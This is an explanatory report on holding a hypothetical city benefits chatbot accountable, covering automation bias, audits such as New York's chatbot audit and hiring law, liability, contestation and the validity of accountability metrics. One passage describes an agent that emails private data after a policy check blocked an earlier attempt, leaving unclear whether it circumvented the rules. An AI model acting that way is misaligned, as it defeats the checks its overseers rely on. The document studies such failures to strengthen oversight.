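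Article 14's requirement about automation bias is probably too weak by itself. The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of their aid's wrong advice even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Training the clerks to be aware of automation bias would help the city meet Article 14, but the city would need to run a planted-error test before and after the training to find out whether the clerks had improved.

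### When the reviewer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can take the blame for failures of automated systems that they had little power to control. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

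One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. Much of the blame fell on the operators, but an indicator on their control panel had made an open valve look closed, because it showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent.

A clerk could end up in the same position. Suppose the clerk compared the answer the resident received with the page it cited and approved it, but the city had not updated that page. The clerk had no way to see the mistake but is named on the approval. The risk is greater because people may blame a caseworker more readily than software.

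Similar problems arise in other professions. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (2026) warns that psychiatrists may defer to an AI while remaining formally responsible for the decisions. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, describes employees who have to defend AI decisions they often do not fully understand.

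A planted-error test can help a forum decide whether it is fair to blame a clerk. If the clerks together catch only five of 30 missed exceptions, a clerk who overlooks another one was probably not unusually careless. The head of benefits, who set the time limit and chose what the clerks could see, should then answer for the review. If nearly all the clerks catch wrong dates and one approved a wrong date without opening the rules, that clerk has more to explain.

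The city should be cautious about using the test to rank individual clerks. If five clerks each reviewed ten of the planted errors and one caught four, the 95% interval for that clerk's detection rate would be about 17% to 69%.

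## How to arrange audits, sanctions and remedies

Suppose an auditor sampled the benefits chatbot's answers and reported that it often refused residents who qualified. The report would not correct any of those answers. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit only supplies information, which a forum then has to understand and use. The city therefore needs an auditor who can find the errors and somebody with the power and a reason to act on the audit.

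### What followed an audit of a real city chatbot

In September 2023 New York City opened an AI chatbot to answer business owners' questions, and it later extended the chatbot to other city matters. Journalists tested it in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and failed to give the correct minimum wage. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and promised the chatbot would get better.

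The New York City Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, examined the chatbot as part of a larger online portal. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes simple tests that anyone could repeat. When the auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but when they asked again it gave a detailed answer. It could help with a summer programme for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", so people with weaker English may have received worse service.

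The office that ran the chatbot replied that over 95% of its answers were accurate and that only about 2.25% received negative feedback. The auditors objected to how it had calculated both figures. Users had asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 people had rated an answer with a thumbs up or down. Fifty of the ratings were negative, which is 71% of the ratings but about 2% of the questions. Neither percentage is an error rate, because annoyed users may be more likely to vote and those who don't vote may not know their answer was wrong. When the auditors divided accurate answers by all the questions asked, accuracy in August came out lower, at between 84.8% and 92.7%.

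The office disagreed with all seven recommendations, including one to test the chatbot systematically for wrong and inconsistent answers. It said it already did this, but gave the auditors only a one-page summary of a test from 2023. A summary by the New York City Comptroller (2025) records that the office chose not to make any changes.

By 4 February 2026, about five weeks after the audit appeared, the city had taken the chatbot down for other reasons. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, needed to fill a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had seen the journalists' reports and suggested closing the chatbot to save money, his spokesperson told The Markup. The journalists had supplied much of the same information as the auditors, but Mamdani had a reason to act on it because he had not launched the chatbot and wanted to save money. Closing the chatbot protected future users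 but did nothing for any business that had already followed its bad advice.

### Three layers of audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes auditing at three layers: the governance of the company that develops the model, the model itself, and each application built on it. The table applies this proposal to the benefits chatbot, using invented findings.

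| Layer | What the auditor examines | What it could reveal about the wrong answer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The model developer's procedures, records and division of roles | The developer knew that the model overlooked exceptions, but nobody had the job of telling customers | Mistakes by the contractor or the city |
| Model | The model's performance, robustness, security and truthfulness before anyone adapts it | The model often overlooks exceptions in long rules | An outdated page or a bad instruction |
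| Application | The chatbot's purpose, its answers and their effects, before launch and in use | The chatbot refuses many part-time workers who qualify | Why the model overlooks the exception |

The layers work best when each auditor uses the others' results. If the model auditor finds that the model handles exceptions poorly, the application auditor should test the chatbot on benefit rules that have many of them. The developer should then receive records of the chatbot's mistakes, and the next governance auditor should check whether the developer acted on them.

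A good result at one layer can hide a problem at another. Mökander and colleagues mention TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, as a way to measure a model's truthfulness. They warn that a model with a high score may still be untruthful in a specialised field. The rules for one city's benefits are highly specialised, so the city could learn little from the score.

The application audit also covers whether the product should exist. Mökander and colleagues want the auditor to check that the product's purpose is lawful and matches the uses the model's developer intended. If the purpose is unlawful, they argue, the product's performance is irrelevant. The auditor of the benefits chatbot would therefore first ask whether the city is allowed to let software tell people that they do not qualify, and then count how often the chatbot is wrong.

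Mökander and colleagues considered extending governance audits to the organisations that build applications, but decided against it because there are so many of them that the audits would be hard to carry out. The New York audit is a good reason to make an exception for public services, since most of its findings concerned how the city ran the project. The city had paid one consultant $2.5 million but could not show that the consultant had delivered the detailed plans its contracts required. It had also used about 50 suppliers and did not plan to move the chatbot out of its test phase. An auditor who examined only the chatbot's answers, or only the model developer, would have missed all of this.

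### Who does the audit

The contractor's own staff can audit the chatbot most easily because they know how it works, can see everything and can test it before launch. They also have the most to lose from a bad result. Diakopoulos would call a check by the product team an evaluation rather than an audit, and thinks the value of any internal audit depends on the auditing unit's power and independence.

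An outside auditor hired by a company depends on that company for its fee. Mökander and colleagues warn that private auditors need good relations with technology companies to stay in business, which increases the risk of collusion. They list alternatives, including a government agency, an industry body and a non-profit organisation. A government agency could be more independent and apply the same tests to everyone, but it might be slow and discourage new products.

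Some of the best evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report comes from pollution control. *Null Compliance*, a study of New York's hiring law discussed below, cites a 2013 experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than the quality of a chatbot's advice.

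The city could copy much of this arrangement. Its audit office, rather than the contractor or the head of benefits, could choose the auditor and pay them from a fund that the contractor contributes to. A second auditor could then recheck a few of the answers that the first one passed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes similar safeguards for audits of the leading AI developers. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but these safeguards would restrict auditors too.

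### What the auditor can see

An outsider with no special access can find serious faults. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to an American emergency call centre that had begun to translate text messages automatically. The service's supplier advertised 55 languages. Two of the visitors, who worked with refugees and immigrants, tried the service in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali. It could handle only formal Arabic, which people seldom use in text messages. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but almost all local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters.

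The visitors could not find out much more. The supplier had given the centre no test results, and staff said that Microsoft, whose service did the translating, did not provide access to the model or its training data. The centre therefore could not show an auditor how often the translations were wrong. The benefits chatbot's auditor would face the same problem if the city had no contractual right to the contractor's test results.

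By questioning a chatbot through its public interface, an auditor can find wrong answers but rarely their cause. With the contractor's logs and instructions, the auditor could see whether the search had returned the wrong page. Access to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, allows further tests. Diakopoulos gives the example of checking whether a little extra training would remove a model's safeguards. Company documents and interviews can show what testing cannot, such as whether somebody warned the head of benefits about a fault before launch.

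Brundage and colleagues express such differences as four assurance levels. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the next level, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines more of the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. An audit report should therefore state how much the auditor took on trust.

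The audit report should also state when its conclusions expire, because the system keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. For the benefits chatbot, the report could name the model version, the instructions and the date of the benefit rules, and its findings would lapse if any of these changed. The contractor would then repeat the tests that the change might affect, which costs less than a new audit.

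The written report matters because it may be all the forum sees. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that regulators and buyers work from the report rather than the code. In the cases it examines, the published rate and another figure the auditor had already calculated supported opposite conclusions. It proposes nine fields that every report should contain. The city could apply this by requiring its auditor to publish the rate of wrong refusals next to the overall error rate.

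### How New York's audit law worked

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent audits of commercial hiring software for bias. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates have had to commission an audit every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The auditor compares groups' selection rates, as the auditors of pymetrics did. The law sets no minimum for the resulting "impact ratio", but American employers usually aim for at least 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule.

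*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
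| Had no openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them be covered. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. An employer without a published audit might also use no such tool, or might have sent its notices by email. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) repeats the 5% figure but describes all 391 employers as covered, which makes an unknown rate of violations look like proof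 that violations are widespread.

The published audits looked very good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers had a reason to hide bad results, because a low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. *Null Compliance* reports that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report that showed two ratios below 0.8. The published audits are therefore not a reliable guide to the missing ones, although this evidence does not prove that the missing ones were worse.

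*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors could leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, and the reports omitted a fifth of the impact ratios on this basis. The exemption is defensible because small groups produce unreliable figures, but it mostly affected indigenous people, and the audits then revealed nothing about them.

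*Applied and Filtered* uses a public employment agency in Barcelona to show how much a narrow audit can miss. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. But an audit of the whole process found five disparities, including one in shortlisting for full-time jobs, where the ratio was 0.758. Likewise, an auditor who checked only the benefits chatbot's overall accuracy could miss that it wrongly refused people who asked about a particular payment.

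The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcing the law and relied on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

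A candidate could therefore do everything right and still not reach the forum. The department had skipped its own checklist and had not asked the city's technology office for help. The department agreed to carry out most of the audit's recommendations, whereas the agency criticised in the chatbot audit made no such promise.

### Newer duties to hire auditors

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. The White House commitments of December 2026 also include outside auditors. Breaking one of these commitments may embarrass a company, but it is not in itself illegal.

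Both apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models, so neither would lead to an audit of the benefits chatbot. They could still help the contractor if the auditors' findings reached customers. Whether the audits change the developers' behaviour will depend on questions New York left open, such as who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who must respond to a bad report.

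Rules that apply only to developers above a certain size leave less room for null compliance, because an outsider can often find out a company's revenue but not how much weight a manager gives to a hiring score. Public bodies have the same difficulty with their own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. The city's technology office replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools, which is progress but doesn't show how many the agencies left out.

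### Reporting deadlines and fines

A forum can act only on failures that it learns about, so some laws require companies to report them.

| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
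| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days for most serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches |

New York's deadline gives the authorities information sooner, but the information is less complete. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. In either state, a developer that does not look for incidents may never have one to report. The deadline therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor the system, and an auditor could check whether the developer has reported every incident in its records.

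The fines differ much more than the deadlines. For a company with a yearly turnover of 10 billion, in either currency, a fine of 1 million is 0.01% of turnover. The AI Act's maximum of 3% would be 300 million, but regulators may impose far less. A fixed fine of 1 million is unlikely to deter a large developer by itself, though the investigation and publicity might.

None of these reporting duties would cover the answer the resident received. The American laws concern events such as deaths, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental rights, but one wrong answer about a deadline or an income limit would probably not count, even if the chatbot were high-risk. The city should therefore write its own reporting rule into the contract. For example, the rule might require the contractor to report,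 within three days, any error that could have led more than ten residents to miss a payment.

### Who gets the money

A fine normally goes to the state, so the resident needs a claim of her own. If she lived in the EU, she could look first to the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so a chatbot launched earlier would normally stay under the old rules.

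The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This would deal with the problem that only the contractor holds the logs. But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses such as a missed benefit. Someone whose health suffered because of a chatbot's advice might have a claim under it, but the resident would need to rely on other law, such as negligent misrepresentation, for which Air Canada had to pay damages.

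Public officials can sue when individuals cannot afford to. Several US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI. Such a suit can force a company to produce internal documents and change its product for everybody. However, the official controls the case and may settle for a penalty and new safeguards without obtaining anything for a particular victim. Until a court rules, these cases show that a forum exists and is asking questions, but not that the company did wrong.

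People who win damages may collect little if the company that owes them is bankrupt. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, went bankrupt after families had sued it over harm to young users. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets are generally paid from those assets first, and people with ordinary damages claims share what remains. Suppose a failed company has $20 million, owes $12 million to such lenders and faces $40 million in other claims. The remaining $8 million would cover 20% of those other claims, so someone with a claim for $100,000 would receive $20,000, minus legal fees.

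Bankruptcy can also make it harder to get an explanation of what a system did. Employees leave, and a buyer may want the software without any duty to account for what it did earlier. If the contractor behind the benefits chatbot went bankrupt, the city might lose the only records of why the chatbot refused the resident. The city should therefore keep its own copies of the logs, the instructions and each version of the documents that the chatbot searched.

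The city can protect the money in advance by requiring the contractor to carry insurance or leave a deposit. Insurance helps only if the policy covers the harm. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, and they recommend that governments require explicit cover when buying from leading AI companies. The same clause would suit a smaller contractor, though some small firms might be unable to bid because they can't afford the premium. The resident is safer than most claimants because her claim is against the city, which will still exist if the contractor goes out of business.

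### The right to contest a decision

Contestation is the affected person's right to challenge a decision and have it reviewed by someone with the power to change it. It differs from a suit for damages because the resident may simply want the payment, and from feedback because nobody has to reply to a thumbs-down.

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome when software alone makes certain decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The city might object that its chatbot decides nothing, as Britain's government wrote of GOV.UK Chat. That defence became weaker in December 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA only calculated scores, and banks decided on the loans. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the banks draw strongly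 on it. It is uncertain whether a court would apply this ruling to a resident who gives up after reading the chatbot's answer, since no official then decides anything.

The city could let residents challenge every "you do not qualify" answer without waiting for a court to settle the legal status of the chatbot's answers. The message could include the answer's reference number and a button to request a decision from a caseworker. Pressing the button would pause the application deadline, so the resident would not lose her payment because of a slow reply. The caseworker would apply the benefit rules and would not have to defend the chatbot's answer.

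Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that organisations routinely deploy language models without a defined route to correction and redress. Having a formal route may not be enough either, as New York's hotline showed. Each month, the city could have staff pose as residents, submit complaints by phone, by email and at the counter, and count how many reach a caseworker.

Contestation also burdens the people it is meant to help, who have to notice the mistake, find time to contest it and trust the office that made it. A resident who believes the chatbot has no reason to complain. The city therefore cannot rely on complaints to find its errors. When it finds one by other means, it should correct it without waiting for a complaint.

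### What 60 complaints show

In this invented example, residents make 60 complaints about the chatbot's answers in a month. The city answers 45 of them on time, corrects six individual cases and changes the system once. The city could cite each figure in an annual report as evidence of accountability.

Sixty complaints about 10,000 answers is a rate of 0.6%, but the chatbot may be wrong far more often. The clerks' review suggested about 25 errors in 500 answers, or about 500 errors in the whole month. Even if every complaint concerned a different wrong answer, only 12% of the errors would have led to a complaint. Complaints might also double with no change in the chatbot if the city made complaining easier by adding the button to each refusal.

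The office answered 45 of the 60 complaints on time, or 75%. This figure measures how quickly the office replies but not whether its replies are right. The city could raise it to 100% by sending everyone a refusal on the first day. The city should also report how late the other 15 replies were, because a week's delay matters much more to someone with two days left to apply than to someone with a month.

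Only the six corrections show a remedy for individuals. They are 10% of the complaints, which might mean that most complaints were mistaken or that the city rejected valid ones. To find out, a caseworker from outside the office could re-examine the other 54. If 18 of those were also valid, the city corrected six of 24 valid complaints, or a quarter. The report should also state what each correction consisted of, because a letter that gives the right rule after the deadline helps a resident much less than permission to apply late.

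One change to the system could be worth more than all six corrections. If the contractor replaced an outdated income limit, it may have prevented the same mistake in hundreds of later answers. But the change might only have been a new disclaimer, like the ones New York added to its chatbot. The contractor should therefore ask the chatbot the questions that led to the complaints before and after the change, and publish both sets of results.

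Correcting the system does not help people who have already received the wrong answer. Suppose the city finds from the logs that the chatbot refused 40 residents because of the old income limit, including the six whose cases the city corrected. The other 34 never complained or had their complaints rejected, and the city still needs to write to them and reopen their deadlines.

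## How to choose measures and check what they measure

The city office could now publish a percentage for almost everything it does about its chatbot, such as the share of answers it logs or complaints it resolves. It would still need to know which of these figures are evidence of accountability. Researchers have published lists of measures to choose from and a method for checking whether a measure captures what its name suggests.

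### A catalogue of accountability metrics

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, found that the catalogues of AI metrics from NIST and the OECD contained nothing on accountability. They compiled their own from 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, such as government frameworks and company guidance. They divide accountability into responsibility, auditability and redressability, and use three kinds of metric: process metrics for what an organisation does, resource metrics for the laws, guidelines and tools it draws on, and product metrics for the documents and software features that result.

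| Part of accountability | Process metric | Resource metric | Product metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Defining who does what when the organisation builds, buys and runs AI | Guidelines such as NIST's framework | Job descriptions and contracts |
| Auditability | Recording versions, configuration changes and conversations | Documentation tools such as model cards | Logs and audit reports |
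| Redressability | Letting people report incidents, and responding to them | Software for tracking incidents | Incident records and a button for feedback |

The scoring is mostly yes or no. An assessor would record that the city lets people report incidents. The assessor could then consider how well the reporting system works, for example whether residents can find the form and whether their reports lead to improvements.

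Of the eleven process metrics, five concern responsibility, four auditability and two redressability. One of the two redressability metrics is built-in redundancy, which means spare components that keep a system running when a part fails. This does nothing for someone who received a wrong answer. Xia and colleagues define redressability to include compensation for harm, but none of the eleven metrics covers whether anyone received compensation. The city could therefore score eleven out of eleven without paying the resident who missed her deadline.

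Xia and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scores may miss much of the complexity, and that someone still has to test whether the metrics work. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), from the same Australian agency, later published *Responsible AI Question Bank*, which turns principles such as accountability into structured questions for assessing risk. A question that requires a name or a date, such as "Who can reopen a missed deadline?", would give more information than a ticked box, provided that someone checks the answer.

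### Indicators for each layer of a system

Chaturvedi and colleagues propose mostly quantitative indicators, arranged in four layers from the model outwards. The last column of the table adds invented examples of how the benefits chatbot could do well on an indicator and still fail a resident.

| Layer | Indicator | How the chatbot could score well and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Completeness of disclosures about the model and its training | The developer fills in every heading but describes a known weakness vaguely |
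| Application | Share of outputs with citations and a statement of uncertainty | Every answer has a link and a warning, but the linked pages do not support it |
| Human review | Override rate, review time and the reason for the type of review | Clerks keep each answer open for six minutes without checking it |
| Governance and redress | Share of incidents closed and of planned audits completed | The city closes every complaint with a standard letter |

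Developers usually test models on public benchmarks, and the same review lists eight such resources, though one of them, OWASP's list of ten security risks, is not really a benchmark. HaluEval, for example, has 35,000 samples for testing how well software detects invented statements, and BBQ has more than 58,000 questions designed to reveal social bias. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the eight measure properties of outputs. None measures whether human review is substantive, whether incidents lead to lasting change, or how well enforcement responds to failures.

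Eight resources are a small sample, but an older and much larger survey found a similar pattern. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers published up to 2023. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest were spread across seven other principles, including responsibility, the closest on the list to accountability. More than half of the measures assessed the model, and 43% assessed its output. The survey found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. It searched mainly computing publications, so it would have missed measures that lawyers or scholars of public administration use.

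The imbalance exists because anyone with access to a model can run it on a fixed set of questions and get a score the same day. A researcher who wants to find out whether a city reopens missed deadlines needs access to the city's files, and the result may not apply to other cities. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest an easier way to start: take documented failures and ask which layer could have stopped each one and which record would have let someone reconstruct it. They acknowledge that published accounts cannot establish what a layer would have caught.

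### Instruments published since the review

Chaturvedi and colleagues ended their search on 31 March 2026. In May, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) still found few benchmarks aimed directly at the accountability of AI agents. It introduced three preliminary metrics: Decision Coverage Rate for traceability, Compliance Verification Rate for auditability, and Interruption Success Rate for whether people can stop an agent.

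Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer a more developed set in *Auditable Agents*. They imagine an agent that reads customer records and emails someone information it should have kept private. The log records both actions, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email or that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them.

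To judge such a case, an auditor must establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Nian and colleagues give two metrics for each. For what happened, one is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the other is the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. This matches the difference between the chatbot's 99% of answers logged and 82% reconstructible, but an average over fields can hide the gap. An answer's record needs nine fields, including the question and the answer. Of the 9,900 logged answers, 8,200 have all nine and 1,700 lack the model version, so the average share of fields present is

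(8,200 × 9 + 1,700 × 8) / (9,900 × 9) ≈ 0.98

The contractor could report 99% on one metric and 98% on the other, even though 18% of the answers could not be fully reconstructed. The other eight fields are little help to an investigator who needs the version.

Another of their metrics, the share of rules for which the record shows whether the system complied, would expose the problem. Nian and colleagues allow three results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Suppose the contract lets the chatbot run only on model versions that the city has tested. For 1,800 of the month's answers, nobody could establish whether the contractor followed this rule.

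Nian and colleagues also report that checking actions before they run and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay is a weak excuse for poor logs. But they define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, so their metrics show whether someone could establish what went wrong, not whether anyone would then have to fix it. There is still no instrument for measuring incident closure or enforcement.

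### Checking that a measure is valid

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI should approach measurement as social scientists do when they study democracy or ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute.

The method begins with the "background concept", which is everything people mean by a word. For accountability, this would include all seven meanings found in documents. The evaluator then chooses an explicit definition and specifies what one would observe if it were met. Only then can the evaluator build an instrument, such as a scoring guide or a program, and take measurements. Finally, the evaluator questions the results and may use what they learn to improve the definition or instrument.

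Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument without first defining precisely what they want to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests for stereotypes, relied on paid online workers but didn't tell them precisely what counted as a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation counts. Settling the definition separately from the instrument also lets more people take part. A resident may be unable to judge a scoring program, but she can object if the city defines "resolved" as "we sent a reply".

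An answer is traceable if someone outside the team can work out afterwards how the system produced it. This should mean that every necessary record exists, so the contractor measures traceability by counting the answers with complete records. To test this count, city staff could ask the chatbot 50 questions over a month, save the replies, and later ask an outside engineer to reconstruct how the system produced each one. If the engineer succeeded with 40, or 80%, the 95% interval would run from about 67% to 89%, which is consistent with the contractor's 82%. If the engineer succeeded with only 25, that would suggest the count had missed something, such as instructions that the contractor had since overwritten.

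The incident closure rate is a much worse measure. Chaturvedi and colleagues define governance closure as whether incidents lead to recorded change in the system, but they propose measuring it by the closure rate. If the city marks all 60 of the month's complaints as closed, its closure rate is 100%, even though it changed the system only once. Dividing changes by complaints would give a score of one in 60, which is too harsh because one change can settle many complaints about the same fault. A better measure would be the share of confirmed errors that no longer occur when someone asks the chatbot the same questions a month later.

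The table applies the seven checks that Wallach and colleagues recommend. The results are invented.

| Check | Reconstructible answers, as a measure of traceability | Incident closure rate, as a measure of lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Face: does it look reasonable? | Yes | Yes |
| Content: does it cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Yes, if it includes every necessary field | No, because staff can close a case without changing anything |
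| Convergent: does it agree with other measures of the concept? | Yes, with the engineer's 80% | No, because many closed errors recur |
| Discriminant: does it differ from measures of other things? | Yes, because it does not rise when answers become more accurate | No, because it rises and falls with the speed of paperwork |
| Hypothesis: does it behave as one would expect? | Yes, because it falls when the provider stops naming versions | No, because it stays at 100% when the city stops making repairs |
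| Predictive: does it predict related events? | Yes, because it predicts which complaints investigators can explain | No, because months with high closure do not lead to fewer repeated errors |
| Consequential: what does using it cause? | More stored conversations, and so more risk to privacy | Pressure to close cases early |

The closure rate looks reasonable but fails most of the checks. It may still be a valid measure of how fast the office clears its files, because validity depends on the measure's purpose. Wallach and colleagues set no fixed threshold for validity, but they want stronger evidence when more is at stake. A measure that decides whether the contractor keeps its contract therefore needs more testing than one the team uses to plan its week.

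### The chatbot's results side by side

The table combines the invented figures for one month of the benefits chatbot. Some of the matches are debatable. For example, a city could log the chatbot's answers to satisfy a rule or to investigate errors.

| Result | Out of | Meaning of accountability | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% logged | 10,000 answers | Proof of compliance, if a rule requires logs | Compliance |
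| 82% reconstructible | 10,000 answers | Traceability | Report |
| 75% supported by citations | 400 sampled answers | Explanation of outputs | Report |
| 2% overridden | 500 reviewed answers | Proof of compliance, since it shows that a review takes place | Oversight |
| 40% of planted errors caught | 50 planted errors | People answer for the system, if someone must explain the missed errors | Oversight |
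| 75% answered on time | 60 complaints | People answer for the system, though the reply may be wrong | Compliance |
| 10% led to a correction | 60 complaints | People answer for the system, with a result for the person affected | Enforcement |

Suppose the city considers 80% a good result. A contract manager who looks at logging would approve the chatbot, and so would an engineer who wants to trace answers. Someone who checks the citations would reject it by a small margin. The clerks' supervisor would worry about the planted errors, and the resident would care most about the last row. Each of them could call the chatbot accountable or unaccountable based on a correct figure.

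The override rate does not suit a pass mark, because neither a high nor a low rate is good in itself. The other six results average 63.5%. Suppose that a year later the contractor can reconstruct 99% of answers, citations support 92%, and the office answers every complaint on time, but corrections have fallen from 10% of complaints to 5%. If nothing else has changed, the average rises to 72.5%. The city could then announce a nine-point improvement even though residents who complain are half as likely to get a correction as they were a year earlier.

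Statisticians sometimes use the geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root, because one very low figure pulls it down sharply. Here it would be about 51% in both years, which removes the false improvement, but a reader still could not tell that corrections had halved.

Setting a minimum for each row avoids the problem. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable only if it meets a separate threshold on each of seven metrics, so good logs cannot make up for missing evidence of who was responsible. The city could require that 95% of answers be reconstructible and that clerks catch 80% of planted errors, and the chatbot would fail both requirements. Someone has to justify these numbers, but researchers give little guidance. Only 27% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected came with an explicit criterion for interpreting them, and few of those came with any discussion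 of where to set the threshold.

Some of what the resident needs to know should be recorded as a yes or no rather than a percentage, such as whether a tribunal can hear her case and overturn the chatbot's answer. If the entry is "no", better figures elsewhere in the table would not give her a forum.

### How good figures mislead

Documents are tempting to use as evidence because they are easy to count. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (Fifth Quadrant, 2024) sorts organisations into four levels by how many of 38 practices they have adopted. The average was 12, and organisations at the top level averaged 28. Counting practices is a reasonable way to see how widely they have spread, but an organisation could adopt 28 and omit the ten that matter most to someone with a complaint.

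Documents may also fail to match practice, a problem that participants in the 2024 workshop on accountable software called "symbolic compliance". Albiston and colleagues add that large companies can afford to build their own compliance tools, while smaller companies ignore the requirements. A count of documents may therefore partly measure an organisation's budget. The city could instead look for an event that each document should have caused. For example, if it has a review committee, it could report how many proposed changes the committee stopped or altered.

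Targets create another problem, known as Goodhart's law: people can find ways to meet a target without improving what it was meant to measure. Suppose the city pays the contractor a bonus if citations support 90% of answers. At present, the cited pages support about 7,500 of the month's 10,000 answers. The contractor could instruct the chatbot to decline 2,000 of the questions that now get unsupported answers. About 7,500 of the remaining 8,000 answers would then be supported, which raises the rate to 94% without improving any answer. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what happens to the people who asked those 2,000 questions. If the chatbot passes them to a caseworker, they are probably better off than before, but if it only apologises, they have lost a source of help. The city should therefore measure both the share of answers with support and the share of questions that end in a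 supported answer or a caseworker's decision. Keeping the test questions secret until after the test also makes gaming harder, though the contractor then needs to see them to correct the faults.

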